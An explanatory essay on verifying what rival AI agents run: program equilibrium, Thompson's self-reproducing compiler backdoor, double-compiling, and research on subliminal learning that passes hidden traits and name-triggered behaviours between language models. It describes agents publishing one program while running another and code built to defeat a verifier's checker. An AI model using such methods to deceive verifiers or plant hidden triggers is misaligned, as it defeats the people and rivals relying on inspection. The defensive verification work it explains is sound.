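# The gap between an inspected program and the physical system actually running

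## What agents hope to gain by reading each other's code

Open-source game theory is the study of games in which each player acts through a computer program and can read the other players' programs before anyone acts. Its standard example is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two players, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

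| A's payoff, B's payoff | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by defecting. A gets 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

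*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of two charitable funds that each have $10,000 left to spend. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar, but each values street cleaning in its own town at 3 units per dollar. Each fund scores 40,000 if both pay for climate work and 30,000 if both clean their own streets. If one cleans its streets while the other pays for climate work, the first scores 50,000 and the second 20,000. Subtracting 20,000 from every score and dividing by 10,000 gives the table above.

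People often escape this trap because they expect to meet again, and cheating would invite retaliation. The two funds won't meet again, because this is the last of their money. Conitzer and Oesterheld make the same point about nuclear war, which is fought only once. Two very powerful AI systems deciding who controls what could be in a similar position. The loser of the first round might not be around for a second, so they would need a reason to cooperate in the first.

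### Program equilibrium

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, found such a reason in the ability of programs to read one another. In his model, each player writes a program in an agreed language instead of choosing an action directly. A shared computer runs both programs, and each can read the other before choosing an action. Tennenholtz took the idea from John von Neumann, who had pointed out that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that the program itself or any other program can open and compare with other files.

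Suppose that both players submit the program "if the other player's program is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect". The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, the other program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. That is less than 2, so neither player has a reason to switch. The pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the players choose programs, and Tennenholtz called an equilibrium of this kind a program equilibrium. It doesn't require repeated play or a court to enforce cooperation, because a player can only cheat by changing its program, and that change makes the other program defect.

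The copy test is older than the name; Conitzer and Oesterheld trace it to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz added a general theorem. In any game, with any number of players, programs of this sort can sustain every achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could limit it to if they all worked against it. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both qualify. Two players who both submit "always defect" are still in equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

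The copy test is also very brittle. If B's program has one extra blank line, the texts differ and both programs defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the AI systems managing two funds might need different code simply because the funds support different causes.

Programs can avoid this problem by reasoning about what the other program will do instead of how its text looks. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed agents that cooperate based on a mathematical proof, but their analysis gave the agents unlimited time to find it. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) proved similar results for agents whose search is limited. Their program DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches every text of up to *k* characters for a proof that its opponent will cooperate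 with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a defector and so never ends up with 0.

DUPOC's behaviour against a copy of itself is much harder to work out, because each program cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Both cooperate if *k* is large enough, although about 95 per cent of the roughly one hundred computer science students and faculty Critch and colleagues asked guessed that the search for a proof would run out and both would defect. The result follows from a version of Löb's theorem in logic. Roughly, if the rules of proof can establish that a short proof of a statement would make that statement true, then the statement has a proof. A short proof that two DUPOCs cooperate would make them cooperate, because each cooperates when it finds one. Such a proof therefore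 exists, and the search finds it. The two programs don't need the same text or even the same programming language. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since re-derived the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Critch and colleagues also studied DUPOC's mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. By the same logic, two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds friendlier than DUPOC. Programs can also cooperate without proofs. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the resulting action. Two such programs simulate each other simulating each other, but every layer has a 1 per cent chance of ending the chain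 with "cooperate", so the chain eventually ends and both cooperate.

### The program that plays

All of these results assume that the program a player shows is the program that plays. In Tennenholtz's model this is true by definition, because the shared computer runs the programs the players submit. Critch and colleagues build the assumption into their notation, in which each agent comes with "a valid copy" of its own source code and the opponent reads that copy.

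The assumption that the inspected program is the one that runs holds in experiments too. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs to play repeated games against each other. They first tested whether models could read such programs, using the code of 239 strategies with revealing names removed. The best model they tried was right 88 per cent of the time about whether a strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. They then told some agents to mislead their opponents through the look or logic of their code, but these agents did not do much better than the opponents they were trying to fool. This is mildly encouraging about models' ability to read code, at least for small programs in simple games. It tells us little about agents that show one program and run another, because the experiment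 always ran the program that the agent had submitted.

Two real agents have no such referee. "A runs this program" is a claim about a physical machine, and it may be false. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency "a strong descriptive assumption", and one of their theorems suggests how much depends on it. Suppose each player can always replace its submitted program, whatever it is, with one that looks exactly the same to its opponent and takes whichever action the player chooses. Then the only stable outcomes (leaving aside players who pick programs at random) are those of the original game, in which nobody reads any code.

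B's program can respond only to what it sees of A's program. If A has a defecting program that B cannot tell apart from A's cooperative one, B must respond to both in the same way. So when B would cooperate, A can switch to the defecting program and get 3 instead of 2. B can do the same, which leaves the players back at 1 each, having gained nothing from reading each other's code. This is the extreme case, in which either side can always switch programs undetected. In simulations where each program got partial information about its opponent, Duclaux and colleagues found that cooperation generally rose as the information improved, so evidence well short of certainty may still be useful.

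### Hotz's objection

Whether superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, would cooperate with each other became the sticking point of a public debate in August 2023. The debate was between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher who co-wrote the 2014 work on proof-based agents, and George Hotz, a programmer known for breaking into locked devices. Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to find ways of cooperating, while Hotz expected them to defect on each other forever. The next day, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), Hotz wrote that he was "99% sure" that two complex systems with limited time could not achieve cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

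Hotz granted that the proofs work for "modal agents", the simple logical programs of the 2014 paper, but he could not see any practical AI system proving such things about another. He added that his source code is the last thing he would want to give someone he was negotiating with. In the debate he also argued that agents have an incentive to send each other false information, including false code. The payoffs do create that incentive. If B would cooperate with an honest program, A gets 2 by sending one and 3 by sending a false program that B believes.

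One reply in the online discussion after the debate was that the agents don't have to reveal their own code. Each could write a separate negotiating program, small and easy to read, and submit it to a neutral computer, which would run the negotiators against each other and announce only the result. The agents themselves could be inscrutable, and even humans could take part. Each side would also have a reason to keep its negotiator simple. As Critch and colleagues point out, DUPOC rewards only cooperation it can verify within its limit, so an opponent made of "spaghetti code" gets no reward for cooperating.

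I don't consider this a full answer, and neither did its critics. It deals well with secrecy and the difficulty of proving things about a huge system, but it does little to solve the problem of lying.

An agent can send a negotiator that bargains in good faith, collect the other side's concession, and then ignore the result. Tennenholtz remarked in passing that the shared computer only works out which actions the programs select, and need not have the authority to carry them out. Two rival superintelligences may have no third party with that authority. B's question then changes from whether A really runs the program it showed to whether the machinery behind A's negotiator will act on the negotiator's output, which is still a question about a physical system. In a more drastic proposal, secure joint construction, the two agents would build a new agent under each other's supervision and give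 it their resources.

### From code to action

*Source code* is the text of a program in a form that people or other programs can inspect. For an AI system built on a neural network, that text has to include the network's weights, the numbers that training produces, because they determine most of what the system does. A *processor* is the chip that carries out a computer's instructions. It generally cannot use source code directly, so another program, usually a compiler, turns the source code into an *executable*, the machine instructions that the processor carries out. The *published program* is the one an agent shows to others and says it runs. The *running system* is all the physical machinery that produces the agent's actions, whether or not anyone else has seen it. The *prover* makes a claim about its own system, and the *verifier* checks that claim.

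Suppose an AI system manages each of the two charitable funds. Fund 1, the prover, publishes a program that will send its $10,000 to a climate charity if Fund 2's program will do the same. Fund 2, the verifier, reads the source code, finds nothing wrong, and commits its own money to the climate. Fund 1's money could still be spent on cleaning the streets of Town 1 in at least four ways, each of which would make a different claim false.

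The *translation claim* is that the executable does what the inspected source code specifies. Fund 1 could publish correct source code and then build the executable with a doctored compiler that replaces the charity's account number with a street-cleaning firm's. Fund 2 couldn't find the change by reading the source code, because the compiler introduces it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made this kind of trick famous in 1984.

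Even if the compiler translates the source code faithfully, the source code itself may be wrong. Suppose the program mishandles leap years, so on 29 February it treats the agreement as expired and pays the street cleaners. Fund 2 read the faulty line but saw no problem with it. This error makes the *behaviour claim* false, which is the claim that the program, if carried out correctly, acts as promised. Fund 2 loses the same amount whether Fund 1 planted the error or never noticed it. Testing the program might not have revealed the error either. Duclaux and colleagues observe that when one player checks another's program only by watching it run on a set of test inputs, the other player can deviate undetected on every input outside that set.

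Even if a program is flawless and faithfully compiled, the physical machine may not run it as published. Fund 1 might load the right executable while Fund 2's inspectors are in the room and load a different one after they leave. Or the processor might contain a hidden circuit that alters the payment order before it leaves the machine. The *execution claim* is that the physical machine carries out the published program, now and later. Including later behavior makes the claim much harder to establish, because the inspection and the payment happen at different times.

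In the final case, the machine runs exactly the program that Fund 2 read and orders the payment to the climate charity on time. But a second computer in another building, which Fund 1 never mentioned, contacts the bank, cancels the order and sends the money to the street cleaners. Everything Fund 1 said about its published program was true, but the *completeness claim*, that no other program or machine acts for the agent, was false. Fund 2 could not have discovered this by studying the program or the machine it ran on, because it would have needed to know what else Fund 1 owned.

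## How clean source code can yield a compromised executable

Fund 2 could guard against a doctored compiler by reading the source code of Fund 1's compiler as well as that of its program. That wouldn't settle the translation claim, because the compiler Fund 1 used is also an executable, produced by an earlier compiler.

### Thompson's compiler

Programmers often write the compiler for a language in that same language, so each version of the compiler translates the source code of the next. In a 1974 security review of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force, Paul Karger and Roger Schell warned that this practice could let a trap door in the Multics compiler "maintain itself, even when the compiler is recompiled" (quoted in David A. Wheeler, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, 2009).

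Ken Thompson turned the warning into a working program. He described it in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He had read about the idea in the Air Force review but could no longer find the review, so he cited an "Unknown Air Force Document".

Thompson began with the old student puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. The usual solution stores the program's text as data, with a gap in it. The program prints the stored text and fills the gap with a second copy of the same text. He pointed out that such a program can carry any amount of extra code, which it will reproduce along with the rest.

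He next showed that a compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source code. In the C language, `\v` stands for a character called the vertical tab. Suppose a C compiler doesn't yet accept this notation. A programmer looks up the character's number, 11, writes it into the compiler's source code, and compiles the code. The new compiler translates `\v` as 11, so the programmer can then replace the 11 in the source code with `\v`. The number no longer appears in the source code, but every later compiler contains it, because each one gets it from the compiler that built it.

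Thompson then used the same method to plant a backdoor. He altered the C compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password of his own for any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler add both alterations whenever it compiled its own source code, using the self-reproducing trick to copy the necessary text. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted the alterations from the source code. Anyone who later built the compiler from the clean source using the installed compiler got another altered compiler, which still added the backdoor when it compiled the clean login program.

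### What happened when people ran it

Thompson kept the code for decades, and in March 2023 he told an audience that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, then asked him for it. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, reports that the attack took 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, which Thompson had finished by June 1975. The code, which is simpler than Cox had expected, checks each line of source code as the compiler reads it. It inserts a few lines into the login program where the typed password is encrypted, so that the program also accepts the password "codenih", and it inserts itself at certain lines of the compiler's own source.

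Cox ran all this on a simulated 1970s Unix machine. He installed the altered compiler, rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source code, and logged in as the system's administrator with "codenih". He also wrote a modern version for the Go compiler. After he reinstalled that compiler from clean source code, a program that should have printed "hello, world" printed "backdoored!".

Thompson had tried his compiler on another group at Bell Labs, and accounts of the result differ. Wheeler wrote in his dissertation that the group never detected the attack. Cox compared many later tellings and concluded that the group noticed something wrong because the compiler grew slightly each time it compiled itself. Thompson told Cox that a bug caused this by adding an extra byte to a stored piece of text. The group eventually broke the copying mechanism and ended up with a clean compiler,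 although Thompson says they never found out what they had broken.

Thompson showed that reading source code isn't enough to rule out a compromised executable, even if the reader also has the compiler's source code and makes no mistakes. He didn't show that nobody can find the alteration, though people often think he did. The alteration exists as bytes in a file, and in Cox's reconstruction the clean compiler took up 10,724 bytes and the altered one 12,918.

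A victim usually has no clean copy to compare with, and recompiling doesn't produce one. When Cox used the altered compiler to compile its own clean source code, the output was another altered compiler. After one more round, the new copy matched the old one exactly, so a victim who rebuilt the compiler and compared the two would have seen no sign of the alteration.

### Double-compiling

Wheeler's answer is to use an independent compiler. Henry Spencer sketched the idea in a short online post in 1998, and Wheeler later named it diverse double-compiling, worked out its assumptions and tested it.

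Suppose the makers of the suspect compiler, A, say they built it from its published source code, using an earlier build of the same source. The independent compiler, T, must be able to compile A's source code, but it can be slow, basic and unsuitable for daily use.

| What the inspector does | Result if A is clean | Result if A is altered like Thompson's |
|---|---|---|
| Compile A's source code with A | An exact copy of A | An exact copy of A, including the alteration |
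| Compile A's source code with T, and call the result X | X behaves like A but consists of different bytes | X behaves as the source code says, without the alteration |
| Compile A's source code with X, and call the result Y | Y matches A bit for bit | Y is clean and does not match A |

The inspector expects X to differ from A, because A and T translate the same source code in different ways. But X and a clean A are translations of the same program, so they should do the same thing given the same input. Wheeler compares this to compiling a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will produce different executables, but both executables will print 4. Here the program is a compiler, and its output is another compiler. X and a clean A should therefore produce the same file when they compile A's source code.

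Suppose that A is Thompson's 12,918-byte compiler. When A compiles its own source code, the result is again 12,918 bytes, and nothing looks wrong. T has never contained Thompson's code, so when T compiles the same source, the result, X, doesn't contain it either. When X then compiles the source, the result, Y, should be the 10,724-byte program that Cox got from a clean compiler, which doesn't match A.

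If Y matches A, the inspector can conclude that A's executable corresponds to its source code, provided several conditions hold. T must translate A's source code correctly, and that source code must describe a compiler that can correctly translate itself. Nothing in T or the machine it runs on may tamper with these two compilations, though T can be malicious in other ways. The inspector must also make the comparison honestly and test the same copy of A that people will use.

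A clean compiler can fail the test unless two more conditions hold. It has to produce the same output every time it gets the same input, and its makers have to describe correctly how they built it. If they built A with an older version that had different source code, the inspector compiles that older source with T and then uses the result to compile A's source. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Cox's first comparison of two altered compilers failed because each contained the name of the file it came from, and the names differed.

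Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. One was a Lisp compiler that another researcher had corrupted in Thompson's style. It translated an ordinary program for computing factorials exactly as a clean compiler did, so a test on that program would not have revealed the corruption, but double-compiling did. Another was GCC, a widely used C compiler, whose main executable of more than six million bytes was identical to the one produced by double-compiling.

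A match establishes only that the source code fairly represents the executable. Someone still has to read the source code and understand it. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which quietly added usage-tracking calls to the programs it compiled. Double-compiling would not typically detect such a feature, because if the compiler's source code openly contains it, A and Y will both contain it and will match.

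The method reverses the usual advantage of attackers over defenders. To pass the test, an attacker would also have to corrupt the compiler T in a way that changes Y by exactly the same bytes. The inspector can choose T after the attacker has finished, repeat the test with other compilers, or write a new compiler and keep it secret.

### Builds that anyone can repeat

Double-compiling depends on *reproducible builds*, in which the same source code and tools always produce the same executable. Compilers often prevent this by writing the current time, a folder name or the user's name into their output. Programmers have to remove these accidental differences before a comparison is meaningful.

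Once they have, outsiders can check an executable without trusting its supplier by compiling the published source code themselves and seeing whether they get the same file. This check would catch Fund 1 if it had compiled one program and published the source code of another. It wouldn't catch Thompson, because everyone who rebuilds the login program with the same altered compiler gets the same altered login program.

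To deal with that, someone has to trace the compiler back to a starting point. The makers of Go build each version of the compiler with an earlier one. Anyone can start from version 1.4, which is written in C, use it to build version 1.5, and continue to the present version. No version has to compile itself, so Cox says an alteration that exists only in an executable cannot stay hidden. However, the chain still starts with a C compiler, which has its own history.

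*The Full-Source Bootstrap*, from Guix, a free software project that builds its programs from source code, describes a network of more than 22,000 packages built up from a single 357-byte program called hex0. Hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the byte that each pair represents. Its own source code is a list of such pairs with comments. Because each pair corresponds to one byte, anyone can check all 357 bytes by hand. Guix therefore counts the executable itself as source code.

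From there, hex0 builds a slightly more convenient tool, which builds another, until the tools are good enough to build Mes, a small C compiler with an interpreter for the language Scheme. Mes starts the more familiar process of building larger C compilers and then everything else. Every step has source code that a person can read. Besides the 357 bytes, the build depends on a separate and much larger program that directs it, and that program needs an operating system and a processor.

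### Two rivals with two compilers

These methods were meant for users who doubt a supplier. Two rivals have a harder problem, because each doubts the other. Suppose Fund 1 brings compiler A and Fund 2 brings compiler T. Fund 2 won't accept an executable from A, since A might add a way to redirect the payment, and Fund 1 has the same worry about T.

The two funds could agree on the source code of a new compiler, C, which is short enough for both to read. Each fund compiles C's source code with its own compiler, and then uses the result to compile C's source code again. The two final executables should match bit for bit. If they do, either both are clean or both contain the same alteration. The funds can then use C to compile their published programs, each on its own machine, and check that they get the same files.

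Fund 1 would like to plant an alteration that serves itself, but Fund 2, as its rival, has no reason to plant the same one. If only one fund cheats, the executables differ and there is no deal. A mismatch wouldn't show who cheated, or whether anyone did, so two honest funds would have to track down every harmless difference, such as a stray timestamp, before they could agree.

The test is weaker if A and T share an ancestor. Suppose someone altered a popular compiler, and the makers of both A and T used it to build their first versions. Both compilers could then insert the same alteration into C, and the final executables would match.

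For this to happen, the old alteration would have to work on a compiler that did not exist when it was made. Thompson's code looked for exact lines of text, so rewording those lines would have disabled it. Wheeler calls this weakness fragility but warns that an attacker can make up for it by including many different triggers. A very capable attacker might write code that recognizes a compiler however its source is worded. Such code would probably be much larger than Thompson's 99 lines, and therefore harder to hide in a small executable.

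If neither fund knows about the alteration, both are exposed to whoever planted it. If only Fund 1 knows, it can follow the whole procedure honestly, pass, and use the hidden code afterwards. Fund 2's best protection is to make T as independent as possible, for example by building it from a seed as small as hex0.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Most people can't follow this advice, but an AI system that can write a small compiler quickly could. It might even write the compiler directly in machine instructions, without using an existing compiler. It might also be able to read A's executable instead of the source code, which Wheeler considered impractical for human reviewers of large compilers. Between two superintelligences, the translation claim may well be the easiest of the four to settle.

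This doesn't end the regress, because the AI system that writes the new compiler runs on software that older compilers produced. In a 2009 mailing-list thread about Wheeler's work, also titled *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Evron said that the chain of trust could go on forever until "at some point you take something on blind faith". Wheeler replied that "compiler" can cover more than the word usually does. An inspector can include the libraries and the operating system in the test if their source code is available, which leaves an attacker fewer places to hide malicious code.

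The processor, the lowest layer, can also be altered. Fund 2 has to rely on its own processor for everything it does, including deciding whether to make a deal at all, so a compromised processor would be a worse problem for it than Fund 1's compiler. Fund 2 can reasonably stop checking its own equipment at the processor, but it has no similar reason to rely on Fund 1's processor.

### Traits hidden in training data

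Training a neural network resembles compilation in that it turns training data, which people can read, into weights that they mostly can't. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect called *subliminal learning*, which undermines an inspector's hope that harmless training data means a harmless network.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls. They then ask it to continue lists of numbers such as 192, 437, 362, and discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers. A second model, the student, starts from the same weights as the teacher but never sees the instruction about owls. The researchers train the student on the remaining number lists, and when they ask for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

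The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats. A student named the cat 3 per cent of the time when training could adjust all its weights, and 87 per cent of the time when training could adjust only a small add-on, a "low-rank adapter", which can change each part of the network in only one direction.

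Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that the effect was a by-product of such adapters (the technique is usually called LoRA). They found that it disappeared under full training and was weak when the adapter was very small or very large. Feng and colleagues traced part of this pattern to the choice of learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When they tuned the rate separately for each adapter size, the smallest adapters passed on the trait most strongly. They also found that full training can transmit a trait but needs far more data.

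Another finding by Nief and colleagues matters more to an inspector. They trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with a standard opening instruction in place. In one set-up, the student named the wolf about 50 per cent of the time with the same instruction and 13 per cent without it, compared with 9 per cent before training. A tester who used different wording could easily have missed the trait.

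The original experiments also suggested an important limit. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the love of owls passed between models with the same starting weights, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, made by a different company. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason. If a student starts with the same weights as the teacher did, then under suitable conditions, training it to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights in the teacher's direction. The student can then pick up traits unrelated to those outputs.

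Researchers now disagree about how strict this limit is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) holds that shared starting weights are required, because without them teacher and student lack the same internal links between a preference and a pattern of numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that, in experiments with small models, traits passed between models with different starting weights, training data and even designs.

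The effect was much stronger when teacher and student were the same model. In that case, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group whose teachers lacked the preference, and their typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19 per cent of students passed that mark, and their typical gain was under 1 point. This gap appeared when students learned from the numbers alone. When they learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which give much more information, students of the same model had no consistent advantage. Shared starting weights therefore seem to help transmission greatly, but are not strictly required.

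*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both results. On this account, the student learns an internal direction that has roughly the same effect as the teacher's instruction. Part of that direction is specific to one model, so it carries over poorly to others.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that one model can pass a triggered behaviour to another, which is closer to a hidden password than a favourite animal is. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and then trained a student model on the teacher's number lists, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and to none of those with men's names. Nobody could have found the trigger or the response by reading the student's training data, just as nobody could have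 found Thompson's backdoor by reading the compiler's source code. However, the student also learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens (the units in which a model writes text), so it had more information than the printed numbers alone.

Thompson made his alteration on purpose, but subliminal learning can happen without anyone intending it. A developer who trains a new model on an old model's output could pass on a trait even though neither model was designed to do so. Common ancestry is therefore a concern for AI systems as well as for their compilers. If two rival systems descend from the same base model, innocent-looking data from one, such as number lists, would be more likely to influence the other.

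Double-compiling has no direct counterpart for trained networks. Two networks that start from different weights will end up with different weights even if both are clean, so an inspector can't check one against the other bit for bit. Repeating the training from the same start would only reproduce the trait, just as recompiling with Thompson's compiler reproduced his alteration. An inspector can still examine the finished network. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the hidden trait of nearly every student they tested from its weights alone. Those traits were simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, and a rare, deliberately hidden trigger would probably be much harder to find.

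## What can be proved about how a program will behave

Suppose Fund 2 has confirmed that Fund 1's executable matches the published source code. Fund 2 must still establish that the program will do what Fund 1 promised. A theorem from 1953 seems to make this impossible, and people sometimes cite it to argue that AI systems could learn very little by reading each other's code.

### Rice's theorem

A program takes an input and either produces an output or runs forever. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. "Outputs 'cooperate' when it reads Fund 2's program" is semantic, because two programs that always give the same outputs either both have it or both lack it. "Is under 100 lines long" is not semantic, because a long program and a short one can give the same outputs. A semantic property is *non-trivial* if at least one program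 has it and at least one lacks it.

Rice's theorem is that, for every non-trivial semantic property, no procedure can determine in finite time, for every program, whether the program has that property. Rice (1953) proved this in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* for properties of the sets of numbers that programs can list. The usual version today is about programs' inputs and outputs.

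The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure solves it in every case. If one did, someone could use it to write a program that reads the text of any program, checks whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the new program would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction.

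Suppose Fund 2 has a checker that correctly decides, for every program, whether it cooperates with Fund 2. This property is non-trivial because some programs have it, such as "always cooperate", and others don't, such as "always defect". For any program P and input x, we can write a new program Q that ignores its opponent, runs P on x, and outputs "cooperate" if P stops.

If P stops on x, Q cooperates with Fund 2. If P runs forever, Q never outputs anything, so it doesn't cooperate. Fund 2 could therefore find out whether P stops on x by giving Q to the checker. This would work for every P and x, so no such checker can exist, because it would solve the halting problem.

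The same method works for any other non-trivial property. If a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, Q should run P on x and then behave like some program that has it. If such a program has the property, as with "never defects against me", Q should run P on x and then behave like some program that lacks it.

Fund 2 can avoid the problem for a single decision by setting a deadline, running the program until then, and treating a missing answer as defection. This doesn't work for a promise with no end date. Suppose that on day *t* a program runs P on x for *t* steps, then pays the climate charity if P is still running and the street cleaners if P has stopped. This program gives an answer every day, but it keeps paying the charity forever only if P never stops. So no checker can decide, for every program that always answers, whether it will always keep its promise. Rice proved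 a similar result for programs that list sets.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building AI systems that always halt, arguing that a computer could then decide whether they are aligned. For that to work, the number of possible inputs must also be limited, as it is in their example of a neural network with a fixed input size.

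### The case against reading code

The online post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* applies the theorem to agents that inspect each other. Its argument has five steps:

1. To trust B because of its code, A must determine from the code that B has some property, such as keeping its promises.
2. That property is semantic and non-trivial.
3. No procedure can decide such a property correctly for every program.
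4. B might be any program.
5. So A can't reliably determine whether B has the property.

The post adds that the problem remains even if the agents are clones, and that an agent couldn't work out its own decision theory from its own code.

Step 1 is slightly too strong, since clones can recognize each other by comparing texts, without analysing anything. The serious mistake is in step 5, because step 3 only rules out any single procedure that is right about all programs, and A only needs to be right about B. One reply to the post points out that a program consisting of "return 0" clearly stops, even though the halting problem is unsolvable. Another mentions Coq and Idris, programming languages whose automatic checks can guarantee that a program will stop.

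Alfonseca and colleagues made a better-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, concluding that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system. A reply from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), draws an analogy with mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have likewise proved that particular operating systems work correctly. Rice had already made this point in his own paper: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

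Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as parts of itself, so a guarantee about the whole would require a guarantee about every program. CSER answered that designers could build an AI system that doesn't do this, and that a system solving real problems would have little reason to.

CSER is right about the logic, but the Pythagoras analogy has a limit. For any system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can check, at least one program runs forever without the system being able to prove it. Otherwise, a computer could solve the halting problem by running any given program while searching for a proof that it runs forever. Eventually, either the program would stop or the search would find a proof. Many programs are open to proof, but a rival could choose one that isn't.

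### When a rival chooses the program

CSER observed that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort", but it had in mind engineers who want to understand their own software. Fund 1 may have a $10,000 incentive to make that effort.

Melo and colleagues describe how an adversary could defeat a verifier's checker. The adversary writes a program that contains a copy of the checker, runs it on the program's own text, and then does the opposite of what it predicts. If Fund 2's checker outputs "cooperates", Fund 1's program defects, and vice versa. Fund 1 can produce such a program mechanically for any checker it obtains.

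Cruder tricks might work just as well. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write code that looked innocent to a reviewer but misbehaved, often because of a bug that could pass for an honest mistake. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at writing such code.

The program that contradicts the checker defeats it only if the checker has to answer yes or no. Fund 2 can allow a third answer, "not established", and refuse to deal with any program that gets it. Fund 1 then gains nothing from a program that is hard to check. Fund 2 only needs to avoid accepting a bad program, not to classify every program correctly.

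### Code that carries a proof

Operating system designers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they wanted the kernel, the core of the system, to run code from strangers. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed that the stranger should supply a proof along with the code. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) gave a fuller account.

The recipient of the code first publishes a safety policy stating exactly what the code must and must not do. The supplier compiles the program and constructs a formal proof that the machine code obeys the policy. The recipient then runs a simple program that checks each step of the proof. If every step is valid, the recipient can run the code as often as it likes without checking again.

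The recipient has to trust its own policy, the rules of proof and the checking program, but not the supplier or the supplier's compiler. Since the proof is about the machine code, it can also expose the kind of doctored compiler that would make the translation claim false.

Suppose Fund 1 promises that its program will send exactly $10,000 to the climate charity and nothing to anyone else. It submits this program:

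```
paid = 0
while paid < 10000:
    send 500 to the climate charity
    paid = paid + 500
stop
```

The proof depends on a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that `paid` equals the total sent to the charity, that nothing has gone to anyone else, and that `paid` is a multiple of 500 no greater than 10,000.

| What Fund 1 must prove | Why it is true |
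|---|---|
| The invariant is true at the start | The program has sent nothing, and `paid` is 0 |
| If the invariant is true before a pass through the loop, it is true afterwards | A pass begins only if `paid` is below 10,000, so `paid` is at most 9,500. The pass sends 500 to the charity and adds 500 to `paid` |
| If the loop ends, Fund 1 has kept its promise | `paid` is neither below 10,000 nor above it, so the charity has received exactly $10,000 |
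| The loop does end | Each pass adds 500, so there are 20 passes |

Fund 1 supplies the invariant, which takes some insight to find. Fund 2's own software works out from the code which statements need proof, then checks that Fund 1 has proved them. A false invariant would make one of these statements unprovable, so Fund 2 doesn't have to take the invariant on trust.

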